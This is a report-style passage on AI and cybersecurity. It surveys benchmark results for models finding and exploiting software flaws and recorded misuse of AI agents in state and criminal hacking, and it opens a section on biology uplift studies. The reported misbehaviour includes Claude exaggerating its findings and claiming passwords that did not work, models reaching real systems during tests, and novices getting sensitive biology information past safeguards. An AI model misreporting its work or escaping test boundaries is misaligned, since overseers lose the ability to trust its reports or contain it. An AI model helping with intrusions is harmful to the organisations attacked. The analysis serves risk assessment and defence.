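*Superintelligence Strategy* still put biology first in 2025, so it can be added to the count as a case where the order did not change. The count leaves out two other series, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index and Shanghai AI Laboratory's frontier risk reports.

The two series that shifted their emphasis toward hacking are not independent of each other, because their publishers overlap. Bengio's UN panel is not independent either, because it repeatedly cites the *International AI Safety Report*.

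## Tests of how well AI finds and exploits software flaws

In the tests behind the reports' wording on hacking, the best models could barely complete beginner exercises in early 2024. By December 2026, they could take over a well-protected practice network without human help.

### Finding a flaw and proving it is real

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker can take advantage of. An exploit is working code that takes advantage of one, for instance by crashing the program or running commands on someone else's computer. Many vulnerabilities never lead to an exploit, and until early 2026 Anthropic's models were far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them.

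*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic searches for software flaws. Anthropic puts a program and its source code in a sealed environment with no internet access and asks the model to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code, guesses where a mistake might be, runs the program to check, and repeats this until it gives up or can write a report with a demonstration. Many copies work at once on different files, starting with those most likely to contain a serious mistake. Another copy then reviews the reports and discards the trivial ones.

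Testers can check most of the results by machine. Many serious flaws make a program read or write memory it shouldn't, and standard tools detect this automatically. Anthropic sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 flaws found by an earlier model, Opus 4.6, and all were real. To check an exploit, testers usually see whether it retrieves hidden text, as in capture-the-flag puzzles. Rating how serious a flaw is takes more judgment, but security contractors who reviewed 198 of the newer model's reports agreed exactly with its rating in 89% of cases.

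Searching for flaws is also cheap. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. One was a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash machines remotely. The run that found it cost less than $50, though nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

A company can therefore demonstrate hacking ability in a few weeks, on software that millions of people use. The ease of checking also skews the evidence a little. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory flaws partly because a machine can verify them, so their results are less informative about mistakes that no tool can recognize, such as a website showing one customer another customer's bills.

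### From puzzles to real software

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its hacking puzzles into four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. Models solved about 10% of the apprentice puzzles in early 2024 and about half by the end of 2025, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. No model solved an expert puzzle before April 2025. Scores rose faster on Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from professional-level competitions. The website AI World lists scores of 17% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and 100% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026.

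The puzzles in these tests are designed to have solutions, but AI agents have also found unknown flaws in widely used software. In an early and well-known case, Google reported in November 2024 that its Big Sleep agent had found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a database engine built into most phones and browsers. The developers fixed it the day they learned of it, before it reached an official release. By August 2025 Google had announced 20 more flaws found by the agent. A human expert checked each one before it went to the software's developers.

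DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran a larger test in the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, also in August 2025. Seven automated systems had to find and patch flaws that the organizers had planted in real open-source programs. According to DARPA, the seven systems together found 77% of the planted flaws, though Bengio and colleagues credit that figure to a single agent. The systems patched 61%. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, which matters because planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones.

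AISI's estimate that the length of hacking tasks AI models can complete doubles every 4.7 months comes from a separate set of tasks. The institute works out how long each task would take a human expert, then finds the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in autumn 2025, that length was 16 minutes. Results from the non-profit METR implied a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks in general, which makes AISI's estimate more believable. But the estimate rests on few models, and human experts had been timed on only a little over a third of the tasks.

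The measure stopped working in 2026 because the tasks were too easy for Mythos Preview. Only six of them would take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI found that the model solved all six every time, even though AISI had deliberately limited how much text it could process.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and gave access only to selected organizations. The model's biggest advance was in writing exploits. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it to find a way into a program overnight and had a complete exploit by morning. The model had no training specifically for these tasks. Carlini and colleagues attribute the change to general improvements in coding, reasoning and independent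 work.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of the expert puzzles and was the first to finish The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. AISI then received a newer version, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. The newer version was also the first model to solve Cooling Tower, a simulation involving industrial control systems, and did so in three of ten attempts.

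Success at a whole attack depends heavily on how reliably a model completes each step. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) models an attack as a chain in which every phase must succeed, so the chance of completing it is the product of the chances at each phase. If all 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard and a model had one try at each, a model with a 90% success rate per step would finish about 3% of the time. At 96% per step it would finish 27% of the time, and at 98%, 52%. In real runs a model can go back and try again, but the calculation shows how a fairly modest improvement can take a model from almost never finishing to often finishing.

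*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) reports results on two new academic tests. ExploitBench uses 41 known, patched flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A program checks how far the model gets through a sequence of 16 abilities, and repeats the check under changed conditions so that a memorized answer fails. Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine with 21 of the flaws. No other model did so with the same tools, though one did so twice with proprietary software around it. ExploitGym is broader, with 898 flaws, and has a two-hour limit. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws and Opus 4.6 on 15.

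### The argument over hype

Anthropic ran or took part in much of this testing and had a commercial interest in making its model look powerful. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a skeptic who complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model and that it was unclear what part humans had played in finding the flaws.

The security startup AISLE raised a different objection, claiming that even some small, freely available models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. A critic replied, in the discussion of the LessWrong forum post *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, that AISLE had shown these models short pieces of code and given them hints. Most then spotted a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, but only one spotted the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. Recognizing a flaw in a selected passage is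 much easier than searching an entire operating system for it, so AISLE's result doesn't show that small models could have replaced Mythos Preview. It does suggest that searching for flaws matters as much as recognizing them, and defenders can pay for more searching.

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published by the research group Epoch AI in June 2026, combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of them about writing exploits, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models equal, partly because they compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on older tests.

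Epoch AI was less sure about finding flaws. Across 21 large organizations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits to organizations searching their own software, so more people were looking, with more money to spend. Older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos Preview reported one minor vulnerability and four false alarms in curl, a data-transfer tool whose code people have checked unusually thoroughly. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than the AI tools the project already used.

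Later results answered some of these doubts. AISI's tests had already addressed the complaint about outside evaluation. OpenAI gave a better answer to the question about human help in September, when it tested its GPT-6 Astra model on a widely used browser and an operating system. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its experts supervised the work but could not offer ideas or steer the research. The model found unknown flaws in both targets and built working exploits. It first broke the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then realized that their copy lacked some of the usual protections. The model needed another 12 hours to break the official release.

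Nobody has settled how much Mythos Preview itself improved the search for flaws on a fixed budget.

### Scores in late 2026

By autumn, the tests that had distinguished Mythos Preview had little room left to measure improvement. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, and OpenAI retired two of its older hacking tests because they had become too easy. Newer tests are harder mainly because they contain no deliberately planted flaws. In the FrontierCyber challenges, described in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular gives models real, current software and hardware and a goal to reach. Irregular also runs CyScenarioBench, a set of long, multistage attacks, for which Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives the newest scores. AISI's hardest practice network, Zero Energy, follows many recommended security practices (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s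 hardest cyber test in five hours*).

| Test | Earlier model | Newer model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, full control | Mythos Preview: 21 of 41 | GPT-6 Astra: 41 of 41 | Cheng and colleagues; OpenAI |
| FrontierCyber | GPT-5.6 Sol: 34 of 226 | GPT-6 Astra: 86 of 226 | Irregular |
| CyScenarioBench, Anthropic models | Mythos Preview: 29.2% | Mythos 5.2: 76.3% | Epoch AI; Anthropic |
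| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol: none | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 | Constantin |

Some of these comparisons are rough. The two models had different numbers of attempts on ExploitBench. Each lab has its own CyScenarioBench tasks, so Anthropic's score cannot be compared with OpenAI's, and the tasks may also have changed between the two Anthropic models. FrontierCyber's difficulty labels are only predictions, and GPT-6 Astra solved a larger share of the "Hard" challenges (39%) than of the "Medium" ones (30%).

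FrontierCyber also bears on Epoch AI's point about money. Irregular estimated that each success across its tests cost about a third as much with GPT-6 Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol, so a larger budget alone does not explain why the newer model found more flaws.

### Doubts about the tests themselves

Test problems can leak into training data, and OpenAI found a clear example. In one ExploitBench task, GPT-6 Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given. It then recalled a different known flaw that the task had not mentioned and used it to take control. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a replacement test with 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after the model's training data ended. The score dropped from 100% to 39%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Some of that drop probably occurred because the model could no longer rely on memory, but the newer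 flaws may also be harder, and the scoring may differ.

Leakage inflated the scores but does not fully account for them. GPT-6 Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new test. During the test, Astra also found two previously unknown flaws, which it could not have memorized.

Bengio and colleagues also raised the concern that models do worse without a program's source code. Many of the best-known results, including Big Sleep's and most of Anthropic's, come from open-source software. OpenAI's card covers a newer test, SRE-Bench, in which models must work out how 262 compiled programs behave without seeing their source. The programs were written privately, which also protects against leaks. Given four tries at each, GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2% of them, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This largely answers the concern for software that an attacker can download and study, but less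 so for a bank's internal system, which outsiders can only probe over a network. OpenAI had been running one test of that kind, CVE-Bench, in which models attack web applications without their source code. It was one of the two tests that had become too easy, but its applications contain publicly known flaws, so leakage could have helped.

Tests of isolated skills also don't show whether a model can carry out a whole attack, and even AISI's early practice networks omitted much of what a real attacker faces. The model started with access to the network, faced no defenders, and was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once it was inside their networks.

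Zero Energy is a much more ambitious test. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) attributes the models' success to attack paths that the builders had not placed there. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier networks. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The models ran with their safeguards off, so ordinary customers would not get this performance. Constantin also lists a misconfiguration as a caveat.

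The strongest remaining doubt is whether AI can break into well-defended targets. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and GPT-6 Astra solved none of the seven challenges in FrontierCyber's "Elite" tier. One of the model's browser exploits worked only because the testers had switched off a protective layer that normal browsers have. Yet OpenAI reported success against a hardened browser and operating system in the same month. This may be partly because OpenAI let the model run for many hours with up to 64 helper agents, but the two companies may also mean different things by "hardened".

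Models have hardly improved at evading detection. GPT-6 Astra averaged 52% on Irregular's evasion tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 51%, while almost every other score rose. An attacker who gets in but is noticed quickly may achieve little. Anterola and colleagues consider practice networks the best public proxy for this kind of ability, but not a direct estimate of how often real criminals would succeed.

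### What the same ability does for defenders

Defenders can use the same skills, and DARPA's competition rewarded patches as well as discoveries. In 2025 Google said that Big Sleep had helped it find a flaw in SQLite that attackers already knew about and seemed about to use. Carlini and colleagues point out that the improvements that help a model patch flaws also help it exploit them, so it would be difficult to build a model that has only the defensive skills.

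They expect defenders to gain more in the long run. They cite as a precedent the fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs and checks for crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard part of defense. Defenders also have the advantage of owning the source code.

The transition could still go badly because AI has made finding flaws much faster without doing the same for checking and patching them. When Anthropic published its results in April, developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. A person had to check each report before it went to a maintainer, who then had to write a fix and get users to install it. Attackers don't have to wait for these steps, and a single unpatched flaw may be enough for them. Epoch AI thought that if abilities like these became widely available,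 organizations would have to patch much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

Test scores are therefore ambiguous evidence of risk. Anterola and colleagues calculate the expected yearly harm from a type of attack by multiplying the number of attempts (*N*), the chance that each succeeds (*P*) and the harm from each success (*h*). The harm due to AI is the difference between the results with and without AI. In an invented example, 1,000 attempts a year with a 2% success rate and $1 million of damage per success cause $20 million of expected harm. If AI doubles the attempts and raises the success rate to 3%, the expected harm triples to $60 million. But if defenders use the same AI to fix enough flaws that only 1% of the 2,000 attempts succeed, the expected harm is again $20 million.

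The tests are strong evidence that AI can find and exploit serious flaws in real software. Whether that leads to more damage depends on things the tests don't measure, such as who gets the best models first and how long hospitals take to install updates. The rise in recorded vulnerabilities in spring 2026 is also ambiguous, because an attacker with a similar model might have found the same flaws, but now that they are recorded, somebody could fix them.

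## Recorded use of AI in hacking by states and criminals

In early 2024, the known cases of attackers using AI involved small jobs such as translating documents and fixing scripts. By September 2026, Anthropic was describing groups whose AI agents worked for hours or days with little supervision, breaking into networks and copying data. Most of the detail comes from companies that sell AI. Government agencies see a wider range of attacks but publish much less about each one.

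### From small jobs to most of the work

In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI named five groups, linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, that had used OpenAI's models for the kind of supporting tasks Bengio described a year later. OpenAI thought its models had given them little that ordinary tools could not. In January 2025 Google similarly reported that state-linked users of its Gemini models worked faster but had gained no new abilities. An FBI official whom TechSpot cited in 2025 also talked mainly about speed and scale. Criminals were using AI to create fake business profiles and write more convincing phishing messages.

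The AI companies could see what people typed into their models but not most of what happened afterwards, so these early disclosures are largely records of requests, like those for biology.

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort them, with some demands above $500,000. Claude helped with the intrusions, chose which files to take and worked out how much to ask for. Anthropic did not name the victims and could not know how many of them the attacker could have hacked unaided.

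The intrusion in which AI did 80–90% of the work followed in November 2025. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had tried about 30 targets and got into a few. According to *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), the group used 30 attack techniques, and dozens of less dangerous Claude users each used about as many. The group was unusual because it had connected Claude to freely available hacking tools, so that the model could run commands itself, look at the results and decide what to do next.

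Only Anthropic has the conversations, so nobody outside the company can recalculate the 80–90% figure. The company admitted that Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings and claimed to have passwords that didn't work. Few companies would invent such a flaw in their own product, so the rest of the account is somewhat easier to believe.

Organizations other than Anthropic also reported a change. FDD (2025), an American think tank, noted that OpenAI and Microsoft had warned of states automating everything from writing code to orchestrating whole campaigns, and that Ukraine's cybersecurity agency had accused Russia of using AI to direct some of its attacks. These reports support the general trend but don't confirm Anthropic's percentage.

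### The 832 banned accounts

Individual cases are weak evidence about the typical attacker, so Guru and colleagues at Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarized what each user had done and matched it to ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' methods, which produced 13,873 observations.

They also gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds up ratings for how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible damage. Because the ratings are added rather than multiplied, someone who built working malware can score fairly high without having attacked anyone. Guru and colleagues state that the score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

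Most of the users wanted help with preparation. Two-thirds (560) developed malware with the model, while only 54 used it to move between computers inside a victim's network. Operations like the one in November 2025 were therefore rare in this sample, though they got most of the attention.

The share of users with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. A hypothetical example shows how much detection might have to improve to explain the whole rise. Suppose 600 low-risk and 300 higher-risk people misuse the model in each half-year. If Anthropic catches 20% of each group in the first half, it finds 120 low-risk and 60 higher-risk accounts, so a third of the sample is higher-risk. If it catches 20% of the low-risk group but 51% of the higher-risk group in the second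 half, the share rises to 56% with no change in the attackers.

Better detection could therefore explain the whole increase, but only if higher-risk accounts became about two and a half times as likely to enter the sample while low-risk ones did not. That would be a big improvement in six months, so at least some of the change in behavior is probably real. The size of the increase is still a little puzzling, because the users' methods barely changed. The median user tried 16 techniques in both halves, and the most common techniques stayed the same. Guru and colleagues found only a modest shift from building malware toward exploring networks and extracting data.

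They also claim that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but these figures can't show that. The 832 are only the banned accounts with enough detail to analyze, and the comparison between the two halves uses percentages. Verizon included some of the results in its 2026 report on data breaches, but they come from the same accounts, so this isn't independent confirmation.

### The cases of September 2026

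Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026, including biological misuse and several other harms. It describes hacking cases in much more detail than the earlier disclosures did.

| Attacker, as Anthropic describes it | Targets | What AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | More than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe | Ran much of the phishing and rebuilt malware that security products had detected | Adjusted the automated workflows and directed the intrusions |
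| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective | Software providers and their customers, an airline, an energy company and others | Did nearly all the work in one theft of login data from more than 40 companies, which took about 34 hours | Set general goals and made extortion demands |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two university students | About 50 organizations | Searched for unknown software flaws around the clock and scouted foreign governments | Used the results and took part in the intrusions |
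| Russian-speaking criminals | About 30 AI companies in four days, after earlier attacks on hotel booking sites | Tested websites for weaknesses and exploited them | Chose targets and sought payment |
| One French-speaking activist | 42 organizations connected with European politics | Scouted targets, reviewed code and helped build a search engine for stolen personal data | Chose political targets and published the data |

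The damage was smaller than the target counts suggest. The activist got into at least 14 of the 42 organizations. Anthropic describes only a few successful thefts by the Chinese-speaking group, which had about 50 targets. The Russian-speaking criminals wanted access to an unreleased Claude model but never got it.

Some of the successful attacks were serious, though. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates took data belonging to about 200 customers of a single software provider. In another case, they used one stolen login token to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. The Russian espionage group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

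Anthropic concludes from these cases that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. The activist's case is the best evidence, since one person ran a campaign that would previously have taken a team. The other cases are less convincing. Anthropic links the Russian group to an established intelligence operation, and one of the Chinese-speaking students had interned at a security company. Such people could presumably do a good deal of hacking without AI. Anthropic never saw the same attackers work without AI, so its estimates of how much AI helped them have no comparison group.

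The company says the cases are the most notable ones it found and are not typical of misuse. It adds that people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. It also reports that a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins, so more autonomy did not always mean more harm.

Outsiders can check parts of this. Anthropic published technical traces, such as internet addresses, that other defenders can look for in their own records. Microsoft had also described, in July 2026, how the Russian group stole data from hotel guests and infected their devices. Microsoft's description supports Anthropic's account of the theft but does not establish how much of the work AI did. Most victims remain anonymous, so outsiders cannot ask them what happened.

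None of the hacking cases involved Mythos or Fable, Anthropic's most capable models. The company credits its safeguards, which is plausible, but this explanation favors the company, and it can only report the misuse it notices. The attackers used weaker models than the ones that performed best in tests of finding and exploiting software flaws. If criminals get models as strong as the best performers but without safeguards, they may be able to do more than the 2026 cases suggest.

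### Warnings from governments

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) predicted in January 2024 that AI would increase the volume and impact of attacks. The NCSC bases such assessments partly on classified intelligence, so outsiders can't fully check its reasoning. In May 2025 it expected the most significant development to be AI help with finding and exploiting software flaws. It also considered it unlikely that an advanced attack would be fully automated from start to finish before 2027, according to a summary by ISMS.online. By late 2026, whether that forecast was right depended largely on how "fully automated" is defined, since agents could carry out most of an operation once a person had picked the target.

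The most prominent warning came on June 22, 2026, from the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). Their statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), predicted that AI would fundamentally transform both attack and defense, and added, "The timeline is not years, it is months." It gave no count of attacks to support this forecast, and CyberScoop pointed out that it did not specifically cite any secret sources or methods either. The agencies may well have had intelligence they couldn't share, but the public had to take the forecast on trust.

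Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported on September 22 that software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. When the NCSC launched its annual review on November 3, its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. Experts had still not seen exploitation rise along with the number of known flaws, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

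Three weeks later, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026), a post by NCSC staff, reported an increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the post at length. Organizations in several sectors had reported incidents involving "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that guide an AI model through the stages of an attack. Developers had made these frameworks for security teams to test their own defenses, but attackers were combining them with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones.

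The two November statements can both be true, though they seem to conflict. The annual review covers the year to August 31, 2026, so it ends just before the rise (NCSC, 2026). They also measure different things. AI-assisted attacks can rise while the total stays the same if attackers switch to AI for break-ins they would have attempted anyway.

The NCSC staff said that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses with tools that were noisy and therefore easy to detect, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks they had seen. But they thought the tools worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. They gave no figures, so the "marked" rise they described could be 20% or 500%.

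The NCSC called the ARTEX framework the most prominent of these tools. ARTEX reportedly played a part in an attack on the European Commission in October. The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX on November 13 and a broader warning about such tools on December 5. According to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026), the FBI said the campaigns had been going on since at least October and had targeted government, law enforcement and other critical sectors worldwide. The FBI did not name any victims or culprits. Earlier that week, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

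*FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the FBI published 102 internet addresses and other traces of ARTEX. The closest thing to a public count comes from outside the government. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a digest of trade-press coverage, mentions a search that found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet by late November. About 90% of them first appeared after the code-sharing site GitHub removed the tool in October, so the removal didn't stop it from spreading. However, the search counted panels rather than attacks, and some of the panels belong to researchers and security teams.

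### Why more reports need not mean more attacks

None of these sources counts attacks in a way that would show a trend.

| Source | Main figures | What outsiders cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2025 | At least 17 victims of one criminal | What the attacker could have done without AI |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | About 30 targets; AI did 80–90% of the work | How much of the work AI really did |
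| Guru and colleagues, June 2026 | 832 banned accounts | How many accounts the company missed |
| Five Eyes cyber security agencies, June 2026 | None; a forecast | The evidence behind the forecast |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Targets and victims in selected cases | How common such cases are |
| NCSC, November 2026 | None | The size of the rise |
| FBI, December 2026 | 102 internet addresses; no incident count | The number of attacks and victims |

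Detection keeps improving. Guru and colleagues describe how Anthropic used what it had learned from the banned accounts to improve its automatic filters, especially for the riskiest behavior. Those filters will presumably catch more of that behavior next year. Government warnings probably improve detection too. Once an agency publishes the traces that ARTEX leaves, organizations look for them and find break-ins they might otherwise have missed or blamed on an ordinary hacker.

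Companies also choose what to publish. Anthropic selects cases that are notable and new, and that selection alone is likely to make attackers look more impressive from one report to the next.

How much hacking a report covers also depends on what it counts as hacking. In summer 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security tests, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords, according to Martin. Some reports may classify these incidents as loss of control instead of misuse, as the UN panel did with the one involving OpenAI and Hugging Face.

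The hardest problem is that many of the attacks would have happened without AI. Suppose a gang breaks into 50 companies a year by hand, then starts using AI and breaks into 60. A list of AI-assisted attacks would grow from 0 to 60 a year, but AI would have added only 10 attacks.

Attacks were already increasing before AI agents became common. The UK's NCSC handled 204 "nationally significant" attacks in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before, according to Security On Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week*. The law firm Slaughter and May noted that UK attacks had risen for the third year in a row. Nearly all of that period came before Anthropic's August 2025 report. AI may have contributed a little, but the figures don't separate its effect from that of better reporting or a few unusually active gangs. An increase in 2026 would need to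 exceed this trend before anyone could confidently attribute it to AI.

Later British figures don't fill the gap. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and linked about three-quarters of them to states. This total is not comparable with the earlier 204 because it covers a different category.

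The reports can also miss attacks, because victims often can't tell whether AI was involved. The FBI confirmed the use of AI in $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost to investment scams in 2025, about 7%, but warned that the real share could be higher because AI-made content is hard to recognize (iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*). CISA, one of the agencies that track attacks, lost more than a third of its workforce in 2025, according to Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025), and a legal protection that had encouraged companies to share information about threats temporarily lapsed.

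Attacks that use open models may soon be a bigger gap in the record. An attacker who runs a downloaded model on a private computer leaves no conversation for Anthropic or OpenAI to find. If criminals move to such models, AI companies could report fewer cases even as attacks increase.

### Whether the change is only incremental

*Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, argues against the idea of a dramatic shift. The federation, an American research and policy group, brought together about fifty experts from government, industry and academia, who broadly agreed that attackers' use of AI had so far been "incremental, not transformative". Criminals still relied on phishing, stolen passwords and known software flaws because these worked and paid well, and one participant argued that this gave attackers little reason to build new tools.

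The federation published this in January 2026, but the experts had met in July 2025, before Anthropic's August and November reports, so they were not rejecting the evidence in those reports. They thought AI agents were still unreliable on long tasks, but they expected change and warned that even brief autonomy might be enough to speed up attacks. The NCSC took a similar view in its 2025 review. According to CPO Magazine, it had seen all the major state-backed groups use AI, but not yet to innovate in significant ways.

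Part of the experts' view, that attackers had little reason to adopt AI, was no longer accurate by late 2026. The experts had assumed that attackers would have to build new tools themselves, but ready-made frameworks removed most of that work. Criminals were abusing ARTEX within weeks of its release in July 2026, and two of the groups in Anthropic's September report used public frameworks.

The claim that AI mostly improves existing techniques has held up much better. Anthropic wrote that none of its September cases depended on an entirely new technique, and the NCSC said the same about the weaknesses it saw attackers exploit in the autumn. The Chinese-speaking group did find previously unknown flaws in a major security product, and the activist used an undocumented one to get into at least four websites. These flaws were new, but finding an unknown flaw and using it to break in is a very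 old kind of attack that AI made easier.

A large enough drop in the cost of attacks could greatly increase the damage they do, even if every technique is familiar, because it can change who gets attacked and how often. If a break-in takes three hours of an AI agent's time instead of several days of a skilled person's, it becomes worthwhile to attack a small firm or a local charity that criminals used to ignore. Anthropic makes roughly this argument, and it is the main reason to doubt that "incremental" is still the right word.

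The experts also thought that AI had not yet changed the balance between attackers and defenders, but the evidence remains mixed. Anthropic argues that the Russian group's automatic rebuilding of its malware could, "at least in theory", let capable attackers get past new defenses faster than defenders can deploy them. The frameworks the NCSC saw, however, were easy to detect. Both observations could be right, since a state intelligence service has more reason to stay hidden, and more skill at it, than a criminal with a free tool.

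David Chismon, one of the NCSC's chief technology officers, argued in September that AI would help attackers more in the short term, because automated defenses were not yet reliable enough to act on their own. In its annual review, the NCSC expected defenders, who control their own systems and can change them, to keep the "structural advantage" if they invest in using AI well. The two views differ mainly in the period they cover. To show whether attackers gained in late 2026, agencies would have to publish the number of successful attacks, with and without AI, and compare it with earlier years. Neither the NCSC nor the FBI included such figures in its warning.

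## What the biological studies found and why they remain inconclusive

Most of the public evidence about AI and biological weapons comes from tests and experiments, not attacks. AI models now answer many laboratory questions better than specialists do, and people with no training in biology answer such questions much better with AI than without it. But in the only large trial in a real laboratory, novices with AI were no more likely to finish the work than those without it.

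### Tests of knowledge

The best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity group SecureBio. Its questions cover how to fix failed experiments and leave out explicitly hazardous material. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it includes every true statement and no false one, so guessing rarely works. Virologists get about 22% of the questions right, even in their own specialties. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of the virologists. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as a reason to study how much such models help people.

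Scores have risen since then. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57% in April 2026, according to *Section 2*, a set of online notes on the document that Anthropic published with the model. Models that anyone can download for free also score well above the experts. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 of them on another SecureBio test, about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens. All 13 scored between 48% and 61%, while the median expert scored below 31%.

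The comparison with experts is a little narrower than it sounds, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could look things up but couldn't ask a colleague. A virologist would normally have days to work out why an experiment failed, and could ask colleagues for help.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether novices could use the biological knowledge in the models. They gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments eight sets of questions and computer tasks, allowing 13 hours for the longest. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information out of the models, despite the safeguards.

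Even the low end of that interval is a large effect. But the models often did better alone than when novices used them. A person who copies a good answer from a model will also score well, so a study of this kind comes close to testing the model a second time. It can't show whether the person could use the answer.

### Written plans for an attack

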